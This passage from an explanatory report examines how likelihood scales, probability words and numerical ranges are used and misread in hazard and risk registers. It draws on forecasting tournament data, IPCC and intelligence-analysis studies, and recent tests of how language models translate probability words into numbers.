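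National risk registers handle small probabilities better, because they exist to list emergencies that probably won't happen. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) scores likelihood from 1 to 5, as the AI template does, but its bands are very different. Staffordshire Prepared (2026), the emergency-planning partnership for an English county, uses the national bands and labels each one. The last column shows which of the yardstick's words apply to each band.

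| Score | Chance | Staffordshire's label | Yardstick's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | Very low | Remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Low | Remote chance |
| 3 | 1–5% | Medium | Remote chance |
| 4 | 5–25% | High | Highly unlikely |
| 5 | over 25% | Very high | Everything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |

Each boundary is five times the one below it (0.2%, 1%, 5%, 25%). Bands like these are logarithmic, so moving up a band multiplies the probability instead of adding a fixed number of points. They separate risks that the yardstick groups together. The Record reported that an earlier edition of the register put the chance of a radiation release from an overseas nuclear site below 0.2% and the chance of a national electricity grid failure at 1–5%. Both would be catastrophic and both are a "remote chance" on the yardstick, but the grid failure is at least five times as likely.

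The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a pandemic from an unknown pathogen at 5–25% and calls that "High", while the yardstick's term for the same range is "highly unlikely". Both labels are defensible, since a 10% chance is high for a national catastrophe and low for most other things, but readers who see only one label could draw opposite conclusions. The yardstick's own band for "highly unlikely" runs from about 10% to 20%, and the 2025 register widens it to 5–25% so that no score falls into a gap between bands.

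Logarithmic bands lose detail at the top instead. A score of 5 covers both a 26% chance and a 99% chance. The 2025 register justifies the low cut-off by noting that all the risks it covers are relatively unlikely. An AI hazard register can't assume that, because it may list bank fraud, which happens every week, beside engineered pandemics. It would need logarithmic bands below about 10% and roughly equal steps above that.

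Probability scores can be less comparable when they cover different time windows. The UK government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years and malicious risks over two, because it judges that malicious threats change faster, and plots both on one grid. An attack and an accident with the same score can therefore have quite different annual rates.

Very small percentages also make arithmetic mistakes more likely. An older British method document, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, included a risk in the national assessment if it had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. The document converts that figure to 0.00001%, but the correct figure is 0.001%, which is 100 times higher. The mistake is hard to spot among so many zeros, and writing "1 in 100,000" avoids it. Even a band from this threshold up to 0.2% would span a 200-fold difference,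 so a register meant to cover extreme risks may need several bands below the national one.

### The accuracy lost by rounding

More bands are useful only if assessors can tell the probabilities apart. The way to test this is to round off a large number of numerical forecasts and measure whether they become less accurate.

The usual one is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, averaged over many forecasts. For a forecast of 60%:

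- if the event happens, the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16;
- if it doesn't happen, the score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Squaring the difference removes the incentive to exaggerate that comes with counting correct calls. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine an analyst in 2012 who believed there was a 60% chance that Syria's president would stay in power that year. If her employer counts correct calls, she does best by stating flatly that he will stay, which earns her 0.6 of a correct call on average. If she instead earns credit equal to the probability she gave to whatever happened, an honest 60/40 forecast earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, still less than the 0.6 she would get by claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, her honest forecast has an expected score of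 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, compared with 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 for claiming certainty.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, moved 888,328 forecasts to the middle of their bands and recalculated the scores. A 60% forecast, for example, became 67.5% under ICD 203's "likely". The forecasts came from tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015, in which 1,832 participants answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became on average. In the table, "superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers each year.

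| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven bands | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% worse | 40.4% worse |
| Three equal bands | 11.8% worse | 236% worse |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% worse | 562% worse |

The superforecasters' percentage losses look alarming because their scores were so low. If a superforecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to the middle of the lowest of seven equal bands, about 7%, raises the score to 0.005, which is roughly thirteen times as bad but still small. A few questions also raise the averages. On the median question, superforecasters lost 1.7% under ICD 203 and 55% with three bands.

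Registers that rate likelihood as low, medium or high use three bands, and with so few the losses become serious even for ordinary forecasters. Of the two seven-band scales, ICD 203 does better because its narrow outermost bands keep more of the information in forecasts close to 0% or 100%.

Fine distinctions near zero weren't clearly worth keeping for forecasters in general. Friedman and colleagues separately tested rounding forecasts in the lowest and highest of the seven equal bands. This made superforecasters' scores consistently and substantially worse. Across all forecasters, it made the average Brier score 3.4% worse but the median slightly better. Rounding improved both the average and the median under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes near-certain forecasts much more heavily when they are wrong. It probably helped because many participants were overconfident, so moving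 a 1% forecast towards 7% corrected an error. An assessor with no track record who writes "0.1%" in a register may be making the same error.

These results don't settle how finely a register should divide rare catastrophes, because large relative errors in small probabilities barely change the Brier score. If the true probability is q, a forecast of p has an expected score (p − q)² worse than a forecast of q. Calling a 1-in-1,000 risk a 1-in-20 risk therefore adds (0.05 − 0.001)², or about 0.0024, to the expected score, and calling a 60% chance 55% adds 0.0025. These penalties are nearly equal, although only the first mistake would lead a government to expect fifty times too many disasters. A scale can lose very little by this measure and still be useless for ranking catastrophes.

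The tournaments also differed from AI risk assessment. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, while the experts in the MIT-led survey were looking five years ahead. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for shorter and longer horizons, but their data included no multi-year questions. The participants were volunteers who gave numbers from the start, so the study simulated the use of words by rounding those numbers and didn't observe analysts who think in words.

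### False precision

Some people still object to numerical probabilities, as the analysts Sherman Kent called "poets" did. The UK government uses words rather than numbers in intelligence reports because most of its judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and it doesn't want readers to take them as overly precise. Mark Lowenthal, whose textbook Friedman and colleagues quote, doubted that the difference between a 7-in-10 chance and a 6-in-10 chance reflects anything more than the analyst's conviction.

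In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst argues that even seven bands are too many and proposes four. The analyst, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, says only a tiny percentage of them used the official scale. This is a serious practical problem, because a scale can't improve assessments if analysts ignore it.

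The tournament data support part of this. On the average question, rounding forecasts did no detectable harm once there were about six equal bands, each about 16 percentage points wide. A typical forecaster's 60% and 70% may therefore carry much the same information, as Lowenthal suspected. Four bands would still be too few for such a question, and the average superforecaster could make use of about 11.

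Practice also partly explains the gap between ordinary and excellent forecasters. Forecasters who had taken a one-hour course in probability, worked in teams or answered more questions could make finer distinctions between probabilities, although the result for those who answered more questions may only reflect their larger sample of forecasts. Education and skill with numbers made no measurable difference once the researchers allowed for overall accuracy. An organisation can therefore train the people who maintain its register instead of hiring statisticians.

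Using words instead of numbers doesn't remove the need for precision. An assessor who writes "very unlikely" under ICD 203 has claimed that the probability is between 5% and 20%, but readers who haven't seen the table won't know that. An assessor who worries that "2%" looks too exact can write "about 2%, and probably between 0.5% and 5%", which is more honest than a bare number and more informative than "remote chance".

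The objection is much stronger for very small probabilities. Nobody has a record of hundreds of resolved forecasts about AI catastrophes with which to show that their 0.1% differs from their 0.01%. An assessor can therefore often defend only a broad band, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100".

Sometimes the evidence does not support even a rough probability. For such cases, Kent used the word "possible" with no modifier, to prompt readers to make contingency plans. The older British method was more demanding for deliberate attacks. A threat with no numerical estimate could still enter the national assessment if there was credible evidence that somebody had the intent and the ability to carry it out, and that the country was vulnerable to it. An AI hazard register could apply the same three tests to a misuse risk and leave the percentage blank until someone can support one.

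## How readers understand probability words and numbers

A published scale defines what assessors mean by "unlikely", but readers may interpret the word differently. Psychologists have measured these interpretations since the 1960s, usually by giving people a phrase or sentence and asking what percentage it conveys. The answers vary widely. Linking to an official table does little to reduce the variation, while putting the percentage in the sentence reduces it much more.

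### How far readers disagree

In *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019) asked 881 Dutch speakers to put a percentage on 29 phrases. Each phrase appeared in an everyday sentence, such as one about whether a hotel was fully booked, so that nobody would have strong expectations about the event. For most phrases, the answers spread over 30 percentage points or more, and for "probable" they ranged from about 40% to 95%. Answers fell within about 15 points only for words such as "never" and "certain".

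Of the participants, 226 were statisticians or ran statistical analyses at least monthly, and their answers varied as much as everyone else's. Most participants were well educated, and Willems and colleagues expect that a more mixed sample would have disagreed even more.

Readers don't treat "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites. On average, they took "likely" to mean 75% and "unlikely" to mean 16%. An assessor who changes "the safeguard is likely to hold" to "the safeguard is unlikely to fail" therefore lowers the implied chance of failure from 25% to 16% without learning anything new.

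"Possible" is the hardest case because readers assign it odds, although Sherman Kent wanted intelligence analysts to reserve it for events whose odds nobody could estimate. The Dutch answers ranged from about 20% to 70%, with a peak near 50%. When a register has no estimate, the likelihood column should read "no estimate", because many readers will take "possible" to mean about 50%.

Words for rare events are just as unreliable. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, pooled studies in which people assigned numbers to phrases for probability in health, and "rare" averaged 10%. If a register uses "rare" for a harm with a 1-in-1,000 chance, readers may, on average, think the harm is 100 times more likely than it is.

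An international register also can't rely on translation to preserve the meaning of a word like "unlikely". Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022), in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, showed grids of orange and grey tiles to 250 people, 50 each for Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin, and asked them to describe the chance of drawing an orange tile. When 40% of the tiles were orange, the Arabic speakers used 15 of the 18 available phrases and the Mandarin speakers used seven. The researchers found no one-to-one match between the phrases of different languages. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, compared how British and Chinese readers interpreted the IPCC's probability words, and the Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the official meanings.

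### Reading with the official table to hand

The IPCC's reports include a scale that defines their probability words, so they are a good test of whether publishing a scale is enough for readers to understand the words as intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois and gave them 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the report's authors intended, and the lowest and highest values they might have meant.

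One group of volunteers saw only the words. Another could click a button at any time to see the IPCC's table. The rest saw a range printed beside each word, either the IPCC's or a narrower one inside it. The table below gives the share of best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's range.

| Term and official range | Word only | Table a click away | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (above 90%) | 75% | 58% | 53% |
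| Likely (above 66%) | 46% | 46% | 37% |
| Unlikely (below 33%) | 55% | 43% | 36% |
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 79% | 67% | 60% |

Most people who could consult the table of official meanings still misinterpreted the two strongest terms. A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, which Budescu and colleagues thought no author of the report could have intended.

Even when the sentence included the numerical range, some readers' estimates fell outside it. For "very likely", the median estimate in that format was 90%, right on the boundary, so many of those misses were probably small. For "very unlikely", the median was 17%, well outside the range. Some of the negative sentences were hard to read because the researchers had made them by replacing "likely" with "unlikely" in the original sentences. In one, it was very unlikely that heat waves would not continue to become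 more frequent. Double negatives like this may explain part of the confusion.

In 2014 the same group published a much larger test, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues). It collected almost 11,000 responses to eight IPCC sentences from 25 samples, covering 24 countries and 17 languages. In half the design, readers saw the words with a link to the table, and in the other half they saw the range printed beside each word. Verma, Howgego and Padma report on the news site SciDev.Net that 27% of answers matched the IPCC's meaning with the link and 40% with the printed range. People opened the linked table only about one time in eight.

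*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that printing the numerical range beside a probability word helped readers consistently across all samples and languages, and made interpretations more similar between languages. Even so, 60% of answers fell outside the printed range. Budescu suggested to SciDev.Net that people's own views of the event may have influenced their answers.

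Part of the problem may be the scale itself. People's everyday meaning of "very likely" is much broader and less extreme than the IPCC's "above 90%", so Budescu proposed moving the boundaries to fit ordinary usage. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) used the American answers to calculate the cut-off points that would maximise agreement, then checked the new scale against the Australian and British answers. About 40% of readings fell inside the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

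Changing only the table brought a real gain, but most readers still interpret the words differently from the new scale. Willems and colleagues conclude that no table can work for Dutch, because people's interpretations differ too much even within one profession. A scale that follows ordinary usage also has a drawback for hazard registers. Its bands are wide at the ends, where catastrophic risks fall and existing scales are already too coarse.

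### The pull towards 50%

In nearly all these studies, readers took the strongest words to mean something milder than the writers intended, especially at the ends of the scale. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) asked 149 British participants what the IPCC's terms meant. On average, participants put "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1%) at 10%, with a median of 5%, and "virtually certain" (above 99%) at 92%.

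Readers who are unsure what a word near 0% means have much more room to guess too high than too low, so their errors don't cancel out and their average guess is too high. Some people also answer "50%" when they mean that they have no idea, but neither explanation fully accounts for the overestimates.

Readers' tendency to pull probability words towards the middle of the scale is weaker for words already near the middle, and can even reverse. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the American intelligence scale, whose "likely" has a midpoint of 67.5%. Readers put it at 73% on average, which is more extreme than intended. Measured against the IPCC's "likely", whose midpoint is 83%, the same 73% would look like a pull towards the middle. So a good part of the effect depends on where the scale's designers set the range for each word. At the ends of the scale, Wintle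 and colleagues found the same pull towards the middle as other researchers.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people most often linked "unlikely" and "improbable" to outcomes that never happen. Asked for an improbable exam grade, for instance, they named one that no student had received rather than one that a few students had. An assessor who writes "unlikely" for a 10% chance of disaster may leave one reader thinking of one in three and another thinking of zero.

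### How common the event usually is

Readers also interpret a probability word according to what they already believe about the event. In an example Willems and colleagues cite from earlier research, "It is likely that it will rain in Manchester next June" suggests a higher probability than the same sentence about Barcelona, because people expect more rain in Manchester. Psychologists call this a base-rate effect, where the base rate is how often such events normally happen. Willems and colleagues chose neutral sentences to avoid this effect, but the average reading of a phrase still differed by up to 25 points between sentences.

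Readers use their existing opinion of a harm to interpret the probability word in a register entry, which makes it harder for the entry to change their minds. Prior opinions about AI risk differ widely. Specialists in the MIT-led survey gave some catastrophes a chance of about 20% by 2030, while estimates from forecasting tournaments put AI catastrophe well under 1%. A sceptic could read "unlikely" as 1% and a specialist could read it as 30% in the same entry, and both would think the assessors agreed with them.

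Studies disagree on whether readers' prior beliefs affect how they interpret probability words. According to Wintle and colleagues, the later IPCC studies found that interpretations varied with readers' ideology and their beliefs about climate change. The 2009 study found no consistent pattern of this kind, and Wintle and colleagues found no pattern by political orientation when they used sentences from intelligence reports. But they didn't ask readers for their opinions on the particular events in the sentences, where a base-rate effect would show up.

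### How bad the outcome would be

The severity of an outcome also affects how people interpret probability words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) reviews experiments on this, including one in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common.

Listeners tend to read a probability word as meaning a higher chance when the outcome is serious, and the usual explanation is politeness. Speakers soften bad news, so a doctor who says that deafness is "possible" may privately think it probable, and listeners learn to correct for that. Speakers do hedge more when the consequences are serious. But a listener who corrects for hedging that didn't happen will overestimate the probability, and one who misses real hedging will underestimate it.

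Most AI hazard registers print a severity score next to the likelihood. A reader may take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability beside a severity of 5 than beside a severity of 2. If the reader then multiplies likelihood by severity in the usual way, severity counts twice, and catastrophic harms get extra weight that no assessor intended. Anyone who thinks catastrophes deserve extra weight can add it openly by changing the severity scale.

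An AI harm that would kill a million people is very severe and has never happened, so its severity should raise the probability readers take "unlikely" to mean, and its rarity should lower it. The experiments held frequency constant to isolate the effect of severity, but frequency varies across a register's entries, so the results can't be used to predict whether readers will interpret "unlikely" as too high or too low a probability for an AI-assisted pandemic. The illnesses in the experiments were also far milder than the harms at the top of an AI register. The word is therefore least dependable for the entries where a misreading would do the most harm.

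### What the phrase draws attention to

"There is a small chance that the fraud will succeed" and "the fraud is unlikely to succeed" can both describe a 10% probability. The first prompts a reader to ask what would happen if it succeeded, while the second suggests that no action is needed. Psychologists call this property directionality. *Probability expression for changeable and changeless uncertainties* gives the standard account, in which positive phrases such as "a small chance" suggest that the outcome will occur and negative phrases such as "unlikely" draw attention to its not occurring.

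The wording of a probability can have a large effect on decisions. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when its chance of working was described as "some possibility" as when it was described as "quite uncertain". A separate group had assigned both phrases the same numerical probability.

Probability words therefore imply advice, even when the assessor doesn't intend any. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and that numbers did the reverse. They also found that when an event given a low probability happened anyway, forecasters who had used a number kept more credibility than those who had used a word. When the event didn't happen, those who had used a word seemed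 more credible. This gives a cautious assessor some reason to prefer words for rare harms, which usually don't happen, but that choice protects the assessor's credibility without helping the reader.

Readers vary more in how they interpret negative phrases such as "unlikely" than positive ones such as "likely". In Wintle and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of readers' estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and about 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This matters for hazard registers because their most important rows will usually need a negative phrase.

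A percentage may draw readers' attention to an event even when the chance of it is low. Bodenberger and Thommes describe research in which people treated low percentages as affirmative, so that "a 5% chance of a leak" made them think about the leak. In a hazard register, it is probably better to err towards making readers think about the harm. A register can at least be consistent by stating every entry as the chance that the harm happens.

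### Comparing the formats

Wintle and colleagues compared ways to show readers the scale behind probability words. They gave 924 people, about half Australian, eight sentences from American intelligence reports. Participants saw the probability word alone, with a link to the official table, with a range that appeared when they hovered over it, or with its range in brackets.

The study measured agreement as the overlap between a reader's range and the scale's range, divided by the total span of the two. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the scale defines it as 5% to 20%, the ranges share 10 percentage points and together span 19, so the overlap is 10/19, or about 53%.

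| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Word with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Word with a range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Word with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the hovering text failed mainly because people ignored them. Only 47% of those with a link opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. Among people who used the link, the overlap was 44%, still far below the overlap with brackets. Most published registers explain their ratings on a separate methodology page, which is equivalent to the link format or worse.

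This evidence doesn't show that the word adds anything once the range is given. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested that by including a format without the word. They gave 1,202 people in Canada and the United States NATO's five-step scale and a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians in danger. The forecast gave the chance that half would survive as "likely", "likely" with its range of 60% to 90%, or the range alone. Other participants saw the low-probability version, and some read about half of the civilians dying instead of surviving.

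Numbers, with or without the word, scored better than the word alone on all three of the researchers' measures of agreement. They also helped people tell low probabilities from high ones, and fewer people defaulted to 50%. Adding the word to the number was no better than giving the number alone.

Mandel and Irwin corrected a flaw in Wintle and colleagues' overlap score, which marks readers down for giving a narrower range than the official one. If the scale defines "even chance" as 40% to 60%, a reader who takes it to mean 45% to 55% scores only 50%, although every value in the reader's range is correct. Mandel and Irwin instead measured how much of the reader's range lies inside the official one, which gives this reader 100%. When they recalculated Wintle and colleagues' results this way, agreement rose in all the formats and the effect of format stayed the same.

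These experiments partly test copying, because readers who see "60% to 90%" and are then asked what the analyst had in mind have the answer in front of them. The results show that readers take in a printed range, but not that they understand a 1% chance or will remember the number a week later.

Mandel and Irwin describe a study of leaflets about a cancer treatment, which compared "common" followed by "up to 1 in 10" with the figure alone. People overestimated the risk of side effects in both versions, but by far more when the leaflet included the word "common".

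The order of the word and the number also affects how people interpret them. The European Food Safety Authority's guidance reports an experiment that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, people tended to think of outcomes at or beyond the edge of what was possible, much as they did with the word alone. When the number came first, their answers were spread evenly around the correct one. This is a reason to put the number first in registers that also use words.

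### Whether the format changes decisions

In most of this research, people report what a word means to them, but a register is meant to influence what they do. Bodenberger and Thommes tested how the wording affects decisions in an online experiment in which 200 people in Britain drew lottery tickets that paid either 200 pence or nothing. The researchers stated the chance of winning as a number for 51 participants and as an IPCC word for the other 149. Participants then named the lowest price at which they would sell their ticket, and it was sold if a subsequent random offer was higher. This gave them a reason to name their true price.

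| Chance of winning | Average payout of a ticket | Average price, number shown | Average price, word shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, "exceptionally unlikely" | 2p | 75p | 76p |
| 25%, "unlikely" | 50p | 98p | 89p |
| 50%, "about as likely as not" | 100p | 120p | 109p |
| 75%, "likely" | 150p | 154p | 140p |
| 99%, "virtually certain" | 198p | 173p | 163p |

At probabilities of 50% and above, people who read words valued the tickets less than people who read numbers. To check whether this was only because they read "likely" as less than 75%, Bodenberger and Thommes repeated the comparison using only people whose own translation was close to the intended number, matched by age and sex. The gap remained, at 23 pence for 75% and 14 pence for 50%.

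They attribute this to ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid bets whose odds are unclear. Someone who correctly guesses that "likely" means 75% is still unsure of the guess, and so values the ticket less. If they are correct, using a word instead of a number changes behaviour even among readers who understand the word, and training readers to use the official scale would not remove the effect.

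The evidence for this is fairly thin. Before matching, none of the gaps was statistically significant at the 5% level. The 23-pence gap has a wide margin of error, from roughly 3 to 44 pence. Each urn held ten tickets, which can't give a 1% or a 75% chance of winning, and a careful participant might have noticed. These were also chances of a gain, and Bodenberger and Thommes cite evidence that ambiguity aversion may hold only for gains of moderate to high probability, so the result may not apply to a register, which lists losses, many of them improbable.

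In the top row of the table, people who read "1%" wanted 75 pence for a ticket worth 2 pence on average, about the same as people who read "exceptionally unlikely". Readers can learn the assessor's estimate from a percentage and still not know how much weight to give a 1% chance. Register entries for rare catastrophes probably need something besides the percentage, such as the expected number of events or a comparison with a familiar risk.

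### The case for words

Organisations still use words, and some of their reasons are good. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of the US National Weather Service's tweets, in which 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words, although the service has numbers for most of what it forecasts. People find words more natural and fear false precision, and a panel whose members disagree can still agree on a word. Readers who are weak with numbers may also misread a percentage. Wintle and colleagues found that people with better numerical skills kept closer to the official scale.

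Printing a range addresses the worry about false precision only if readers notice how wide the range is. In a 2009 study by Budescu and colleagues, readers who saw a narrow range, such as a band of five or ten points, gave narrower estimates than those who saw the IPCC's full range. A numerical range can therefore show readers how imprecise an estimate is. The researchers suggest that "likely (66–85%)" and "likely (80–90%)" could appear in the same report for events whose evidence differs, a distinction the word "likely" can't make on its own.

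A panel whose members' estimates run from 60% to 90% can print that range. The word "likely" would hide their disagreement, and readers would also disagree about what the word means. Budescu and colleagues suspect that readers often disagree more than a report's authors do.

Another objection is that people's numerical estimates are unreliable. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review, accepts that numbers are the ideal format but notes that intuitive percentages are poorly calibrated and overconfident. This problem is in the estimate itself, so an overconfident assessor who writes "almost certain" instead is just as overconfident, and the error is harder to detect.

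Several studies have found that people who send estimates prefer words and people who receive them prefer numbers. Mandel and Irwin mention the suggestion that senders like words because verbal estimates are hard to prove wrong. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which senders used vague language strategically to persuade. One used online participants, and in the other academics described research results to government policymakers. An assessor who privately puts a likelihood at 57%, and wants a bigger budget, can write "probable" without lying and let readers assume it means 75%.

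Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put a score out of ten beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts at first resisted using numbers, especially percentages, because they feared seeming scientific. They got used to the scores, and the head of the trial reported that using them made analysts pay more attention to their judgements.

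Words still have a modest role, because people who skim a summary can take in a word more easily than a column of figures. In *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*, participants criticised a words-only scale for giving too little detail, but several thought it had value and wanted the numbers printed alongside. A register can give both by writing "about 2% (remote chance)", which adds two words and keeps the number first.

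### Language models as readers and writers

Language models now summarise documents like hazard registers and can draft the entries, so their use of probability words also matters. They learned these words from people and reproduce much of how people use them, including the confusion about what they mean.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 probability words. Their paper, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, compares the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the words in the same order as people and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give higher numbers for the rest. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

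If a model uses probability words the same way when it writes as when it reads, a person will usually read its "unlikely" as a lower probability than the model meant. In a hazard register, this makes the risk look smaller. The difference is small for most words, and there is only weak evidence that it is larger for negative words such as "unlikely".

Petridis and colleagues also tested each model's consistency. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked the same model in a separate query what number that word meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5. For four smaller models, including GPT-5.4 nano, the average difference was 26 to 28 points, which is worse than the 25 points that would result from answering 50 every time. A company that uses a small, cheap model to turn percentages into words could get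 words nearly unrelated to the percentages.

Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same probability word a higher number when it came with a statement they rated as true. People show the same bias, but much more weakly. A model that summarises an entry about a rogue AI may therefore shift the probability word towards its own estimate of how likely a rogue AI is, which is a stronger form of the base-rate problem.

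Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how nine models turn numbers into words. They simulated 100 forecasts with different probabilities and margins of uncertainty, set each in six contexts, from floods and cancer to restaurant recommendations, and had the models choose from the IPCC's seven terms. Models usually picked the same word when given the same input again. But they sometimes gave a stronger word to a lower probability, and changing only the context could change the word. They did considerably worse when they had to describe how uncertain a forecast was. Giving the models the exact figures, so that they had nothing to calculate, made them less sensitive to context but didn't eliminate the errors.

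This result has two limitations. Seven of the nine models were open, and most of those were small. The score also measures only whether a model uses higher-likelihood terms for higher probabilities, with a penalty for leaving some terms unused, so a model could score well and still disagree with the IPCC's ranges.

The words models use to say how sure they are of their own answers also need translating. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the values that people give to 115 expressions of uncertainty. They then had two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, answer test questions and say how sure they were. The human values for the models' phrases predicted which answers were right better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics. Predictions improved when the researchers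 calculated a separate value for each phrase and each model, based on how often the answers containing that phrase were correct. "Likely" from one model is therefore a different claim from "likely" from another, and a register that puts both in one column has the same problem as one that mixes the British and American scales.

A register's keepers can avoid most of this by never asking a model to choose the word. They can store the number, the range and the period, and use a short script to look up the matching term on a named scale, which gives the same answer every time. If a model writes the summary, they can instruct it to copy the figures unchanged and use a second script to check that each figure in the summary appears in the register. If a model has to interpret other people's words, they can first repeat Petridis and colleagues' two-way test on it, which took 150 trials per model.

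## Rating the evidence behind an estimate

Suppose two companies each enter a 20% chance of voice-cloning fraud in their registers. One based its estimate on the records of a hundred similar firms, and the other on reports from ten. Readers need a confidence rating to see that the first estimate has more evidence behind it. The rating applies to the estimate, not the fraud, so it can rise as the assessors learn more even if the criminals' behaviour doesn't change.

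The IPCC has published a detailed procedure for rating the evidence behind an estimate. US intelligence agencies use similar words without an agreed procedure, and their readers have struggled to interpret the ratings.

### The IPCC's ratings of evidence and agreement

Mastrandrea and colleagues ask the scientists writing each chapter of a climate report to rate two things before choosing a level of confidence.

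Assessors start with the evidence, which they label "limited", "medium" or "robust" based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The type might be measurements, theory, computer models, an understanding of the mechanism or expert judgement. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of high-quality work support the same conclusion. Independence matters because five analyses of one dataset provide little more evidence than one analysis.

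Next they rate agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". Agreement means how far the whole scientific community, not just the chapter's authors, accepts the finding. It can be low even when the evidence is consistent, for example when three small surveys that share a method give the same answer but most specialists doubt the method.

Then they combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for this, so two teams with the same pair of ratings may choose different levels, as long as confidence rises with better evidence and wider agreement. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they can state a level or go further and give a probability. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report the two ratings without a level. In cases between these, they give a level when they can defend one.

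This flexibility is the scheme's weak point, since readers can't work out the level from the ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore require a "traceable account", a written description of the evidence, how the assessors weighed it and what they assumed. A register can do the same in two or three sentences per entry, which will probably be more useful than the level itself.

Each rating applies to a single finding rather than a whole topic. When one finding depends on another, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest evaluating each separately. In the voice-cloning fraud broken into steps earlier, a company might have good evidence from staged calls that its staff believe cloned voices, but almost none about how many criminals will try the fraud. A single rating for all the steps would not show which one most needs research.

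A claim should be only as precise as the evidence allows. Assessors may know that fraud attempts are rising without knowing how fast, or know a loss only to the nearest factor of ten. They can still give a level of confidence for the direction or the rough size. When the evidence is overwhelming, they can state the finding as fact, without a confidence rating. They should present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and explain why they included them. Possible catastrophes are such an area, so assessors shouldn't delete them from a register just because the evidence is thin.

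The IPCC's 2010 guidance made confidence purely verbal, so "high confidence" doesn't stand for a probability of being right. In the previous round of reports, the confidence scale had numbers attached, and two of the three working groups sometimes interpreted and used the confidence and likelihood scales differently from each other.

### Undefined levels in US intelligence

Under the current version of ICD 203, the American standard, analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their own understanding of the topic. ODNI also wants them to name the causes of their uncertainty, such as old or missing information, and to identify signs that would raise or lower that uncertainty. But the directive has no criteria for deciding which combinations of these factors amount to high, moderate or low confidence.

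A National Intelligence University research paper, later released by ODNI (2024), covers the consequences using information up to April 2019. Analysts seldom used explicit confidence levels before the controversy over the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. That estimate gave confidence levels without explaining what they meant, and its analysis was flawed. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether analysts expressed uncertainty or confidence properly. Under the first version of ICD 203, issued in 2007, analysts had to state a level of confidence and explain its basis, but the directive didn't define the levels.

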